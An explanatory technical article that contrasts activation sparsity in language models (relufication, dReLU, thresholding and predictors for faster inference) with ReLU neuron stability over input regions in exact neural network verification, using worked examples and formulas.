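# Activation sparsity on typical inputs and ReLU neuron stability over an input region

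## ReLU neurons, input regions and exact verification

In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron applies the rectified linear unit, max(0, x), to the number it has computed, so it outputs either zero or a positive number. The question of how many neurons output zero on a particular input is easy to confuse with the question of which neurons never switch between zero and non-zero anywhere in a whole set of inputs.

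An engineer who wants to run a network with less computation needs to know how many activations are zero, because a computer can skip the arithmetic that uses them. A researcher who wants to prove that a network behaves properly on every input in some set needs to know which neurons never switch between active and inactive on that set, because each one removes a case distinction from the proof. Both speak of "inactive neurons", but the engineer means neurons that output zero on a given input, while the researcher means neurons that output zero on every input in the set.

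### One neuron on two inputs

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, sums the results and adds a constant, its bias, to get its pre-activation. A whole layer computes *Wx* + *b*, where *x* is the list of incoming numbers, *W* the table of weights and *b* the list of biases. An activation function then turns each pre-activation into an output. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* that without activation functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear transformation.

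The ReLU function has two linear pieces, and a neuron's phase is the piece its pre-activation falls on. A neuron is active if its pre-activation is above zero, and it outputs that value unchanged. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs zero.

A small network in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), by Duong, Xu and colleagues, has two inputs and a first hidden neuron with the pre-activation

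$$0.4x_0 - 0.5x_1 - 0.8.$$

On the input (0, 0), the neuron's pre-activation is −0.8, so the neuron is inactive and outputs 0. On the input (2, −1), the pre-activation is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.5, so the neuron is active and outputs 0.5.

The active set of an input is the set of neurons that are active on it. Many papers write this set as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per neuron, and call it an "activation pattern". A network with *n* neurons has at most 2<sup>n</sup> patterns. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons outside the active set, usually averaged over a dataset. A neuron is stable over a set of inputs if it keeps the same phase (active or inactive) on all of them, and unstable otherwise.

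### Regions and datasets

The set in question is the input region, meaning the inputs over which someone wants to prove a property. The standard choice starts from one input *x*, say an image, and takes in every input *x′* within a distance ε of it in the maximum norm:

$$\{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The maximum norm of a difference is the largest change in any single coordinate. So if pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, a pixel at 0.5 may take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, regardless of the other pixels' values. With two inputs the region is a square, and with a 28-by-28 image it is a cube in 784 dimensions. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, call this the canonical benchmark of the field.

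The oldest verification benchmark, ACAS Xu, uses a different kind of box. Its network advises an aircraft on avoiding a collision, and each region is defined by intervals on five measurements, such as distance and relative speed. One property requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in.

The example neuron's region is also a box, with *x*<sub>0</sub> between −2 and 2 and *x*<sub>1</sub> between −1 and 1. Over that box its pre-activation ranges from −2.1 to 0.5, so the neuron is unstable. It is active only in a small triangle at one corner, about 8 percent of the area. The neuron outputs zero on about 92 percent of inputs drawn uniformly from the box, so it might well count as sparsely active, but a verifier must still account for the inputs in the triangle.

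Unlike a data distribution, an input region has no typical or rare points. The ε-box around a photograph contains every version of it with faint static that changes each pixel by at most ε, and hardly any of these versions would appear in a dataset. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give this as the reason a network cannot learn robustness from data alone. Robustness is defined over all vectors near *x*, including those that appear in no training set.

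The boxes include static that no camera will produce, which is a reasonable objection to using them. Cordeiro and colleagues partly share this concern. They hold that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will actually meet, which usually make up a small part of the input space. In most cases, however, nobody can define that part mathematically. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) notes that it is unclear what a "reasonable" input would be for handwritten digits, and assumes that inputs close to a valid test example are reasonable too. The boxes are therefore a stand-in for the inputs a network will meet. A better argument for them is that an attacker can choose the input. Changes too small for a person to see can make an accurate image classifier fail, and an attacker finds such changes by searching the box, however improbable the resulting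 images are as photographs.

### What an exact verifier decides

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) states the verification problem in its usual form, which is to show that *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *x* in the region. For a classifier, *f* can be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The network classifies every input in the region correctly if the minimum of this difference over the region is positive for every rival, and it misclassifies at least one input if the minimum is negative for some rival.

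Exact verification, also called complete verification, determines which of these holds. It requires an algorithm that is both sound, meaning it never gives a wrong answer, and complete, meaning it always terminates (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*). Methods that need less computation are still sound but don't always reach a verdict. They compute a lower bound on the true minimum. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one leaves it undecided, since the true minimum might still be positive.

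In practice, time limits make the difference between exact and inexact verifiers less clear. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the field's annual competition. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a timeout. A correct proof or valid counterexample earned ten points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. An exact verifier that ran out of time therefore scored no better on that task than an inexact one that answered "unknown". Xiao and colleagues found that exact verifiers can run out of time often. On a small digit classifier, with an hour for each image, theirs proved robustness for only 19 percent of the images they tried.

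### Fixed phases and the search over cases

The difficulty comes entirely from the phases. Take a network with one hidden layer, and let *D* be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The network's output is

$$W_2 D (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here *D* depends on *x*, because different inputs have different active sets. If every neuron keeps one phase over the whole region, then *D* is constant and the output is (*W*<sub>2</sub>*DW*<sub>1</sub>)*x* + (*W*<sub>2</sub>*Db*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>), which is an affine function of *x*. Deeper networks reduce to an affine function in the same way, one layer at a time.

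Minimising an affine function over a box takes almost no work. For *c*·*x* + *d* on the ε-box around a centre *x̂*, each coordinate moves to whichever end lowers the value, and the minimum is

$$c \cdot \hat{x} + d - \epsilon \sum_i |c_i|.$$

With every phase constant, exact verification comes down to evaluating this formula once for each rival class.

When some neurons switch inside the region, their switching boundaries cut it into cells, and the network is affine on each cell. If there are few enough cells, a program can check them all. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) does something similar for networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of 32 neurons. The maximum over the input box must lie at a point where three planes meet, chosen from the 32 switching planes and the six faces of the box, so there are 8,436 triples to check. This approach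 is infeasible for images with hundreds of pixels because the number of intersections grows too quickly with the input dimension.

Practical verifiers search instead. They first compute bounds on every pre-activation, which settle the phases of some neurons. Then they pick an undecided neuron, split the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive, and compute bounds again in each case. Some verifiers pass the same choices to a mixed-integer solver. The small network of Duong and colleagues, for example, has four hidden neurons and so 16 conceivable patterns. The property to prove is that its first output exceeds its second everywhere in the box.

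From the bounds alone, the verifier can tell that one of the four neurons is always active, which leaves three undecided. It splits on one of these. In the inactive half, the lowest possible first output is 0.0001 above the highest possible second output, so that half needs no more splitting. In the active half, it is 0.0941 below, which doesn't settle whether the first output is always larger, so the verifier has to split that half again.

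Every undecided neuron can double the number of cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) attributes this difficulty to the choice between active and inactive at each neuron, without which the problem is solvable in polynomial time.

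A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Xiao and colleagues expected a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need splitting, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 that all need it. They offered this as an intuition, but *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes experiments that support it. Computation time correlated with the number of ReLUs whose phase the verifier could not prove constant, but not with the total number of ReLUs.

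### Two reasons to replace a smooth activation

Most large language models replace ReLU with smooth functions of similar shape, mainly GELU, which multiplies *x* by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and SiLU, which multiplies *x* by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) lists PaLM and Llama among the SiLU models and Falcon among the GELU models. Developers chose these functions for slightly faster convergence and slightly better final accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch with each function and found similar performance, so they think the advantage is marginal at best.

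One reason to go back to ReLU is speed. At a pre-activation of −1, SiLU outputs about −0.27 and GELU about −0.16, and the next layer has to multiply these values by its weights. ReLU outputs exactly zero, so the hardware can skip the corresponding weights. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore replaced the activation functions in trained Falcon and Llama models with ReLU and trained the models further to recover accuracy, a procedure they named relufication.

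Exact verifiability is a separate reason to use ReLU. A smooth function has no straight pieces, so splitting into cases, however many, never reduces the network to affine functions. It is not known whether an exact algorithm for smooth networks can exist. Isac and colleagues proved that deciding verification questions for networks with sigmoid and tanh activations is equivalent to a problem Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s, whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) derives a positive answer, but only by assuming Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory. Useful proofs about smooth networks are still possible, but without a guarantee of an exact verdict. Current tools bound smooth functions from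 above and below, and the problem becomes NP-complete, like the ReLU case, if a small error in the result is allowed.

ReLU outputs exact zeros and is piecewise linear, but some other activation functions have only one of these properties, so a conversion that serves sparsity may not serve exact verification, and vice versa. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) built a GPT-2-sized model for a solver to check and replaced GELU with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. LeakyReLU is piecewise linear, as the solver requires, but produces no zeros to skip. (Somani also had to remove the normalisation layers and replace some attention heads with small programs.) Squared ReLU, by contrast, outputs zero for negative numbers and the square of positive ones. *BitSparse* (2026) reports about 93 percent zeros in the feed-forward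 layers of Nemotron-H-8B, a language model that uses squared ReLU. Fixing every neuron's phase does not make that network affine, because active neurons still square their inputs.

Conversion to plain ReLU avoids both mismatches and puts a model's feed-forward layers into a form that an exact verifier can handle in principle. The verifier's running time then depends on how many neurons keep one phase, either always active or always inactive, across a box of inputs. When the conversion is done for speed, both the further training and the measurement of zeros use individual inputs rather than a box.

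## Activation sparsity on typical inputs and the computation it saves

Large language models do most of their arithmetic in feed-forward blocks, which process one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, put the share at over 80 percent in larger models. The simplest kind of block has two weight matrices. The up projection turns the token's vector into a longer list of pre-activations, one per neuron. The activation function turns each pre-activation into that neuron's output, and the down projection combines the outputs into a vector of the original length. Published sparsity figures usually count the zeros in the list that enters the down projection.

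For one token *x* and one layer of *N* neurons with outputs *h*<sub>1</sub>(*x*), …, *h*<sub>N</sub>(*x*), activation sparsity is

$$s(x) = \frac{\#\{i : h_i(x) = 0\}}{N}.$$

A layer with 5,632 neurons, 911 of them active, has a sparsity of about 84 percent. The figure for a whole model averages this share over *T* tokens and *L* layers:

$$S = \frac{1}{TL}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} s_\ell(x_t).$$

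Mirzadeh and colleagues took their tokens from the validation set of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, so the same word can activate different neurons in different sentences.

### Why a zero saves a row

Let *h* be the list of neuron outputs and *W* the down projection, with one row *W*<sub>i</sub> per neuron. Their product is a weighted sum of the rows:

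$$hW = h_1W_1 + h_2W_2 + \dots + h_NW_N.$$

A neuron that outputs zero adds zero times its row, so the computer can leave that row out and still get the same sum.

In a block with two inputs, four neurons and two outputs, the pre-activations for some token might be −1.2, 0.5, −0.3 and −2.0. ReLU turns them into (0, 0.5, 0, 0), a sparsity of 75 percent. If the rows of the down projection are (3, 1), (2, −4), (−1, 5) and (0.5, 2), the full product takes eight multiplications and gives (1, −2). Only the second activation is nonzero, so computing 0.5 × (2, −4) gives the same result with two multiplications.

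The up projection also takes eight multiplications, and the computer can't skip any of them, because it has to compute the pre-activations to find out which are negative. The total for the block therefore falls from 16 to 10, a saving of 37.5 percent. In a block with two matrices of equal size, if a share *s* of the activations are zero, skipping them saves *s*/2 of the multiplications.

When a GPU generates text for a single user, it has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang et al., 2023) estimates that a model with 175 billion parameters, running on eight GPUs, needs about 18 milliseconds of arithmetic to generate 128 tokens and 2,600 milliseconds to move the weights. Skipping a row of weights saves its transfer as well as its multiplications, provided that the row occupies one continuous stretch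 of memory, since GPUs fetch memory in blocks.

Weight sparsity is harder to exploit this way because its zeros are usually scattered through the matrix. They are also the same for every input, whereas the rows that activation sparsity lets a computer skip change from token to token. When a computer processes several tokens together, it can avoid loading a row only if that row's neuron outputs zero for all of them.

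### Relufication in two stages

Mirzadeh and colleagues converted Falcon and Llama in two stages. In Falcon, they replaced the GELU between the up and down projections with ReLU. Llama's blocks are gated, which means that they have a third matrix, the gate projection, whose activated output multiplies the up projection's output neuron by neuron:

$$h = \sigma(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot (xW_{\text{up}}).$$

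In the original model, σ is SiLU. With ReLU in its place, a neuron outputs zero whenever its gate pre-activation is negative. The researchers then trained the modified models on 30 billion tokens of web text, about 3 percent of the trillion tokens used in Llama's original training.

This first stage leaves most of the computation unchanged because the down projection accounts for only about 30 percent of it. The matrices applied to the output of a normalisation layer (the attention projections and the first matrices of each feed-forward block) account for about 55 percent. The second stage added ReLUs directly after the normalisation layers, so that these matrices would receive zeros too, and used 50 billion tokens for training.

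| Model | Zeros entering down projection | Zeros entering up projection | Zeros entering attention projections | Billion operations per token | Mean accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 0% | 0% | 6.6 | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B, stage 1 | 94% | 0% | 0% | 4.1 | 65.2% |
| Falcon 7B, stage 2 | 95% | 56% | 56% | 2.2 | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4% |
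| Llama 7B, stage 1 | 62% | 0% | 0% | 4.8 | 67.1% |
| Llama 7B, stage 2 | 65% | 67% | 51% | 2.9 | 66.4% |

Both models used less than half of their original computation and lost two points of mean accuracy. The loss was larger on some tests. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, Falcon's accuracy fell from 74.5 to 67.6 percent.

A smaller model would also need less computation, so the researchers compared the two approaches using OPT, a family of models that used ReLU from the start. After the second stage, the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT needed 2.8 billion operations per token and scored more than 2 percent above the score they interpolated for an unmodified OPT that needs the same number of operations.

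Most of the zeros that relufication produces come from pre-activations that were already negative in the original model. The distribution of pre-activations in Falcon and Llama hardly changed during the extra training, so the share that were negative in the original model predicts the sparsity of the converted one. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) found the same in smaller networks. In MaxViT-Tiny, an image classifier trained with GELU, 70.5 percent of pre-activations were negative but only 1.5 percent of outputs were zero. After one epoch of training with ReLU, 74.0 percent of outputs were zero, and accuracy had fallen from 70.30 to 70.15 percent.

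It may even be worth planning the switch to ReLU from the start. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that models trained with SiLU and then fine-tuned with ReLU were much better than models trained with ReLU throughout. This is slightly at odds with the view of Mirzadeh and colleagues that the choice of activation function barely matters, although both results favour conversion to ReLU.

### Shifted ReLU and dReLU

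Llama gained far fewer zeros than Falcon because more of its gate pre-activations lie above zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues responded with a shifted ReLU, max(0, *x* − *b*), which outputs zero for any input up to *b*. They estimated from the distribution of Llama's pre-activations that *b* = 1 would set 95 percent of them to zero. In their tests, accuracy stayed close to that of plain ReLU.

A shifted ReLU is an ordinary ReLU with a lower bias, because subtracting *b* from the pre-activation *w*·*z* + *c* gives *w*·*z* + (*c* − *b*). Lowering the bias moves the boundary at which the neuron switches, which may make the neuron more or less stable depending on the input region.

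Song, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Turbo Sparse*, found a smaller gain from the shift, measuring 67 percent sparsity in a relufied Llama-2-7B and 71 percent in a version with shifted ReLU. They also list the original SiLU model at 40 percent, which must include small nonzero values because SiLU outputs zero only at a pre-activation of exactly zero. The rise from 40 to 67 percent therefore understates the gain in rows that a computer can skip without changing the result.

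They traced the limit to the gated design. Relufication changes the gate and leaves the up projection as it was, with many negative values that still count as non-zero. Their alternative, dReLU, applies ReLU to both:

$$h = \max(0, xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot \max(0, xW_{\text{up}}).$$

A neuron now outputs a non-zero value only if both factors are positive. If a third of the gate values and half of the up values were positive, independently of each other, one neuron in six would be active, for a sparsity of 83 percent. Training produced higher sparsity than this. TurboSparse-Mistral-7B, converted from Mistral-7B with 150 billion tokens of training, averages 90 percent zeros. In the larger TurboSparse-Mixtral-47B, each layer has eight feed-forward blocks ("experts") and uses two of them per token. The blocks in use average 85 percent zeros, so only about 4 percent of a layer's feed-forward neurons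 are active.

The converted Mistral-7B scored 63.7 percent on a set of six benchmarks, against 61.6 percent for the original, but the training data probably explains the gain better than dReLU does. The data included mathematics, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 40 to 51 percent, while the score on the common-sense test WinoGrande fell from 79 to 76 percent. For a cleaner comparison, the team trained two 300-million-parameter models from scratch on the same 5 billion tokens, one with dReLU and one with a SiLU gate. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 28.45 with dReLU and 28.48 with SiLU. When the team kept only the largest tenth of each layer's values, perplexity rose to 29.19 with dReLU and to 112.36 with SiLU.

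Gating complicates exact verification even when the activation is ReLU. With every ReLU's phase fixed, a gated block still multiplies one affine function by another, so its output is quadratic. Relufication therefore makes Falcon's feed-forward blocks piecewise linear, but not Llama's, which are gated. Gated blocks that use dReLU aren't piecewise linear either.

### Models trained for sparsity

By 2026, researchers were also training models to be sparse from the start. Cetin and colleagues trained gated models with ReLU on the gate and added an L1 penalty to the training loss, a small coefficient times the mean absolute value of the entries of *h*. The penalty pushes these entries towards zero, and with ReLU they can be exactly zero. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active without the penalty (the 84 percent example above). With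 the coefficient they recommend, the average was below 30, so over 99 percent of the entries were zero. Mean accuracy was 46.2 percent, compared with 46.4 percent for the non-sparse model.

They also wrote GPU programs that use these zeros to speed up computation. The program for running a trained model computes every gate pre-activation and stores the values and positions of the positive ones. For each positive one, it loads that neuron's column of the up projection, computes the up value, multiplies it by the gate value, and adds the neuron's row of the down projection, scaled by this product, to the result. The program therefore uses the up and down projections only for active neurons, but it still computes the full gate projection, so a third of the block's multiplications would remain even with perfect sparsity.

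The measured gains are much smaller than two thirds. The 2-billion-parameter sparse model processed text 20.5 percent faster than its non-sparse counterpart and used 17 percent less energy per token. Part of the gap must come from attention, which the method doesn't make sparse, and part probably comes from the hardware. GPUs are so well optimised for dense matrices that standard sparse routines often run slower, despite doing less arithmetic. At the end of 2025, Tasou and colleagues still considered most of the potential of sparsity unused in production systems.

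Squared ReLU produces many zeros without any penalty. The 93 percent (92.73 before rounding) that *BitSparse* reports for Nemotron-H-8B is a mean over 256 batches of text, and the lowest batch mean was 91.76 percent. Modded-NanoGPT, a much smaller model, began training at about 50 percent sparsity and rose quickly to 82 percent. The starting value is what one would expect if random weights make pre-activations negative half the time. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) also reports natural sparsity above 90 percent for squared ReLU.

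BitSparse stores only the non-zero activations that training needs later, which cuts memory per token by about 30 percent for Nemotron-H. It still multiplies the full matrices, so these zeros don't save any multiplications. A sparsity figure alone therefore doesn't determine how much computation a system saves.

*Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) converts already trained models by replacing SiLU with a variant of ReLU during further training. It adds an L1 penalty that adapts to reach a chosen sparsity, and reports 90 percent zeros with a small loss in prediction quality.

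### Small values and predicted zeros

Someone who wants to skip rows in a SiLU model without retraining it has to ignore values that aren't zero. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, do this with a threshold *t*:

$$s_t(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |x| \le t,\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Their method, TEAL, chooses *t* from sample text so that a desired share of values falls below it, and applies such thresholds to the inputs of all seven matrices in a transformer block. At 50 percent sparsity, models generated text up to 1.8 times faster. But the perplexity of Llama-3-8B rose from 5.87 to 6.21 at 40 percent sparsity, 6.67 at 50 percent and 9.06 at 65 percent.

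RoShift, a later refinement, starts from the observation that SiLU outputs cluster around values other than zero. Song, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *RoShift*, subtract each neuron's median *m* from its activated gate value *g* before they drop small values. With *u* for the up projection's output, the block computes

$$(g \odot u)W_{\text{down}} = ((g - m) \odot u)W_{\text{down}} + (m \odot u)W_{\text{down}}.$$

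The last term is a fixed matrix times the block's input, so RoShift computes that matrix once in advance. When *g* − *m* is small and RoShift sets it to zero, the neuron still contributes as if its gate value were the median. RoShift also rotates the vectors that enter other matrices, which concentrates their effect on the output in fewer coordinates. Across five models, its mean accuracy was 1.6 points above TEAL's at 50 percent sparsity and 3.3 points at 60 percent. Generation was up to 1.72 times faster than with the full model.

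Predictors are meant to avoid computing even the pre-activations. In Deja Vu, Liu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network for each feed-forward block, using activations recorded on 500 text samples, to predict which neurons would matter for the current token. The GPU then loads only those neurons' weights. For OPT-175B, this roughly halved the time per token, with no drop in average accuracy up to 75 percent sparsity.

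The guesses were right more than 99 percent of the time in early layers and about 93 percent in the last ones. Wrongly selecting an inactive neuron adds some unnecessary computation, while leaving out an active one removes its contribution from the output. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, use low-precision copies of the weights to choose the neurons and then compute the chosen ones exactly. They report generation up to 1.99 times faster at 70 percent feed-forward sparsity. The speed tests in *Turbo Sparse* also relied on predictors, even though dReLU produces exact zeros.

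These differences matter for proofs because skipping exact zeros leaves the network's function *f* unchanged, apart from rounding, while thresholds and predictors replace it with another function, *g*. The change is clear with a threshold, since *s*<sub>t</sub> jumps from 0 to *t* as its input passes *t*, whereas a network built from ReLU or SiLU is continuous.

A proof that *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 throughout an input region therefore doesn't show that *g*(*x*) ≥ 0 there, or vice versa. To carry the result from *f* to *g*, someone would have to prove that *f*(*x*) ≥ δ and |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ δ for every *x* in the region. Unchanged benchmark scores don't establish such a bound, because they average over test texts. Relufication also changes the function, so a property proved for a relufied Falcon may not hold for the original model.

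### Averages over sampled tokens

*S* is an average, and individual tokens can lie far from it. Cetin and colleagues recorded the activations of their 1.5-billion-parameter sparse model on about a million tokens. A layer's maximum number of active neurons per token was often more than ten times its mean. Fragments of web addresses and of contractions such as "doesn" activated the fewest neurons, while words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many, as did the first tokens of a sequence. *S* would therefore differ between a chemistry text and a list of links.

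The figure for Nemotron-H looks steadier, with the lowest batch mean less than one point below the overall mean, but each batch mean already averages over many tokens and layers. The next batch could also have a lower mean than any of the 256 observed, and the lowest observed mean doesn't limit the sparsity on a single new token or the phase of any particular neuron on an unseen input.

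## Neuron stability over an input region and the binary variables it removes

A verifier, by contrast, needs to know a neuron's phase on every input in the region. Write *z*(*x*) for the neuron's pre-activation and *X* for the region. The neuron is stably active if

$$\min_{x \in X} z(x) \ge 0$$

and stably inactive if

$$\max_{x \in X} z(x) \le 0.$$

A neuron is unstable over an input region if its minimum pre-activation there is below zero and its maximum is above zero. If either is exactly zero, the neuron is still stable, because both pieces of the ReLU output zero at that point. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) uses the same definition.

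The neuron with pre-activation 0.4*x*<sub>0</sub> − 0.5*x*<sub>1</sub> − 0.8 was unstable on its box, where *x*<sub>0</sub> runs from −2 to 2 and *x*<sub>1</sub> from −1 to 1. If *x*<sub>0</sub> only goes up to 0.75, the highest pre-activation is 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0, and the neuron is stably inactive. Stability therefore depends on both the neuron and the region. Shrinking the region can make unstable neurons stable but cannot make stable neurons unstable, so a count of stable neurons means little without the region's size.

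### Encoding one neuron

A mixed-integer program minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some unknowns restricted to whole numbers. In a ReLU network, each layer's weights and biases give linear equations, and the input box gives two inequalities per input. Only the ReLU needs a whole-number unknown.

Suppose the verifier knows that *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* < 0 < *u*. It can then describe the neuron's output *a* by

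$$a \ge z,\quad a \ge 0,\quad a \le uq,\quad a \le z - l(1-q),\quad q \in \{0, 1\}.$$

With *q* = 1, the fourth condition becomes *a* ≤ *z*, which together with *a* ≥ *z* gives *a* = *z*, and *a* ≥ 0 then requires *z* ≥ 0. With *q* = 0, the third condition becomes *a* ≤ 0, which together with *a* ≥ 0 gives *a* = 0, and *a* ≥ *z* then requires *z* ≤ 0. The binary variable *q* thus indicates the phase. For the neuron above, with *l* = −2.1 and *u* = 0.5, the two upper limits are *a* ≤ 0.5*q* and *a* ≤ *z* + 2.1(1 − *q*).

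If *l* ≥ 0, the case *q* = 1 covers every input in the region, and the verifier can replace all five conditions with *a* = *z*. If *u* ≤ 0, the case *q* = 0 covers every input, and the verifier can replace them with *a* = 0. In both cases, the neuron needs no binary variable.

Solvers handle the remaining binary variables by first ignoring the restriction to whole numbers. If *q* may take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper limits on *a* combine into

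$$a \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

This is the straight line from the point (*l*, 0) to the point (*u*, *u*), and it lies above the ReLU everywhere between them. The gap is widest at *z* = 0, where it equals −*ul*/(*u* − *l*). For the example neuron that is 1.05/2.6, or about 0.40, so the relaxed program allows an output of about 0.40 when the neuron's actual output is 0.

Such errors accumulate through later layers and can push the computed minimum below zero when the true minimum is positive. The solver must then branch on some neuron's *q*. Inside each branch, that neuron is linear and its relaxation error disappears, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains. Tighter bounds also help with neurons that stay unstable. For example, raising *l* from −2.1 to −0.1 would reduce the widest gap from 0.40 to 0.08.

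### Active neurons count as much as inactive ones

A stably active neuron removes one binary variable from the verifier's problem, just as a stably inactive one does, but inactive neurons are far more useful for skipping computation. If a layer's biases are so large that every neuron is active throughout the region, its activation sparsity is zero and no row of the next matrix can be skipped, yet the layer is affine over the region and adds no cases to the verification.

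A stably inactive neuron makes the program slightly smaller because its output drops out of every later sum, while a stably active neuron still requires an equation. Zhong and colleagues' preprocessing method removes most of this difference by deleting stably inactive neurons and merging stably active ones.

They illustrate it on a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and five hidden neurons. One hidden neuron is stably inactive and three are stably active, which leaves one unstable neuron with output *h*. Substituting the known phases into the two outputs gives

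$$y_1 = x_1 - x_2 + 1 - h, \qquad y_2 = 3x_1 + x_2 + 7 + h.$$

The affine part now replaces the three active neurons. Many verifiers don't accept connections that skip a layer, so the method carries this affine part through two new neurons, one per output, with biases large enough to keep both active. The method can replace any number of stably active neurons in a layer with as many neurons as the next layer has. It works backwards from the last hidden layer because the output layer is usually small.

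The reduced network computes the same outputs as the original on every input in the region, so a proof about either network's outputs there also applies to the other. This guarantee is stronger than the one thresholds or predictors give, but it holds only inside the region, so a new region needs a new reduction.

On average, the reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLU neurons. The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose newer version won the 2025 competition, ran about 1.5 times faster on them. The speed-up is much smaller than the reduction, probably because α,β-CROWN would never have branched on most of the deleted neurons. Deleting them makes each bound faster to compute but leaves the neurons that require branching.

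### The worst case and the usual case

If *U* neurons are unstable, they have 2<sup>*U*</sup> combinations of phases, which Zhou and colleagues give as the worst-case number of subproblems for any exact verifier that distinguishes the phases. Making ten of the neurons stable divides this number by 1,024. For activation functions with *K* linear pieces, the number is *K*<sup>*U*</sup>, so it grows faster with *U* for a function with three pieces, such as one that clips values at both ends.

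Verifiers seldom come near this number. One digit classifier that Xiao and colleagues tested had an average of 278 unstable ReLUs per image. The number 2^278 has 84 digits, yet the solver averaged 6.4 seconds per image.

Some combinations of active and inactive neurons never occur. With a single input *t* between 0 and 1, neurons with pre-activations *t* − 0.3 and *t* − 0.6 are both unstable, but the second is never active while the first is inactive, so only three of the four combinations occur. Bounds also eliminate many combinations at once, because a branch whose lower bound is positive needs no further splitting.

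How much branching the verifier has to do depends on which neuron it branches on first. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives an example with two neurons in which branching on the first rules out its inactive case. If the verifier branches on the second neuron instead, neither case determines whether the first is active, so it has to branch again.

*U* is still a useful measure. Xiao and colleagues found that solving time correlated strongly with the number of binary variables, though some images with few binary variables also took a long time. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the worst case remains exponential, whatever progress verifiers make in competitions.

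### Fewer than one binary variable per neuron

Verifiers conventionally use one binary variable per unstable neuron, but in the last hidden layer they can manage with fewer. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, start from the identity

$$\max(0, z) = \frac{z + |z|}{2}$$

and ask which of the absolute values really need a binary variable.

Suppose the verifier minimises 2*a*<sub>1</sub> − 3*a*<sub>2</sub>, where *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are the outputs of two unstable neurons in the last hidden layer. Lowering *a*<sub>1</sub> lowers the total, so the minimisation reduces *a*<sub>1</sub> to the larger of *z*<sub>1</sub> and 0, which is the correct ReLU output. The conditions *a*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *z*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0 are therefore sufficient for the first neuron. Raising *a*<sub>2</sub> also lowers the total, and only the two upper limits, which contain *q*, keep it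 from exceeding the ReLU output.

A minimisation thus needs binary variables only for unstable neurons with negative weights, and a maximisation only for those with positive weights. If there are *N*<sub>−</sub> of the first kind and *N*<sub>+</sub> of the second, computing both a lower and an upper bound with SART takes *N*<sub>−</sub> + *N*<sub>+</sub> binary variables for this layer, half of the 2(*N*<sub>−</sub> + *N*<sub>+</sub>) otherwise needed. A single robustness check is one minimisation, so it can save anywhere from none to all of the layer's binary variables, depending on the signs of the weights.

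The argument does not apply to neurons in later layers, because their equations include the outputs of earlier layers. Xu and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no exact encoding can use fewer binary variables for these neurons. This result must be about networks in general, since it does not hold for some special networks. If every weight after the first layer is non-negative, for example, minimising the output pushes all activations down together, and the program needs no binary variables in any layer.

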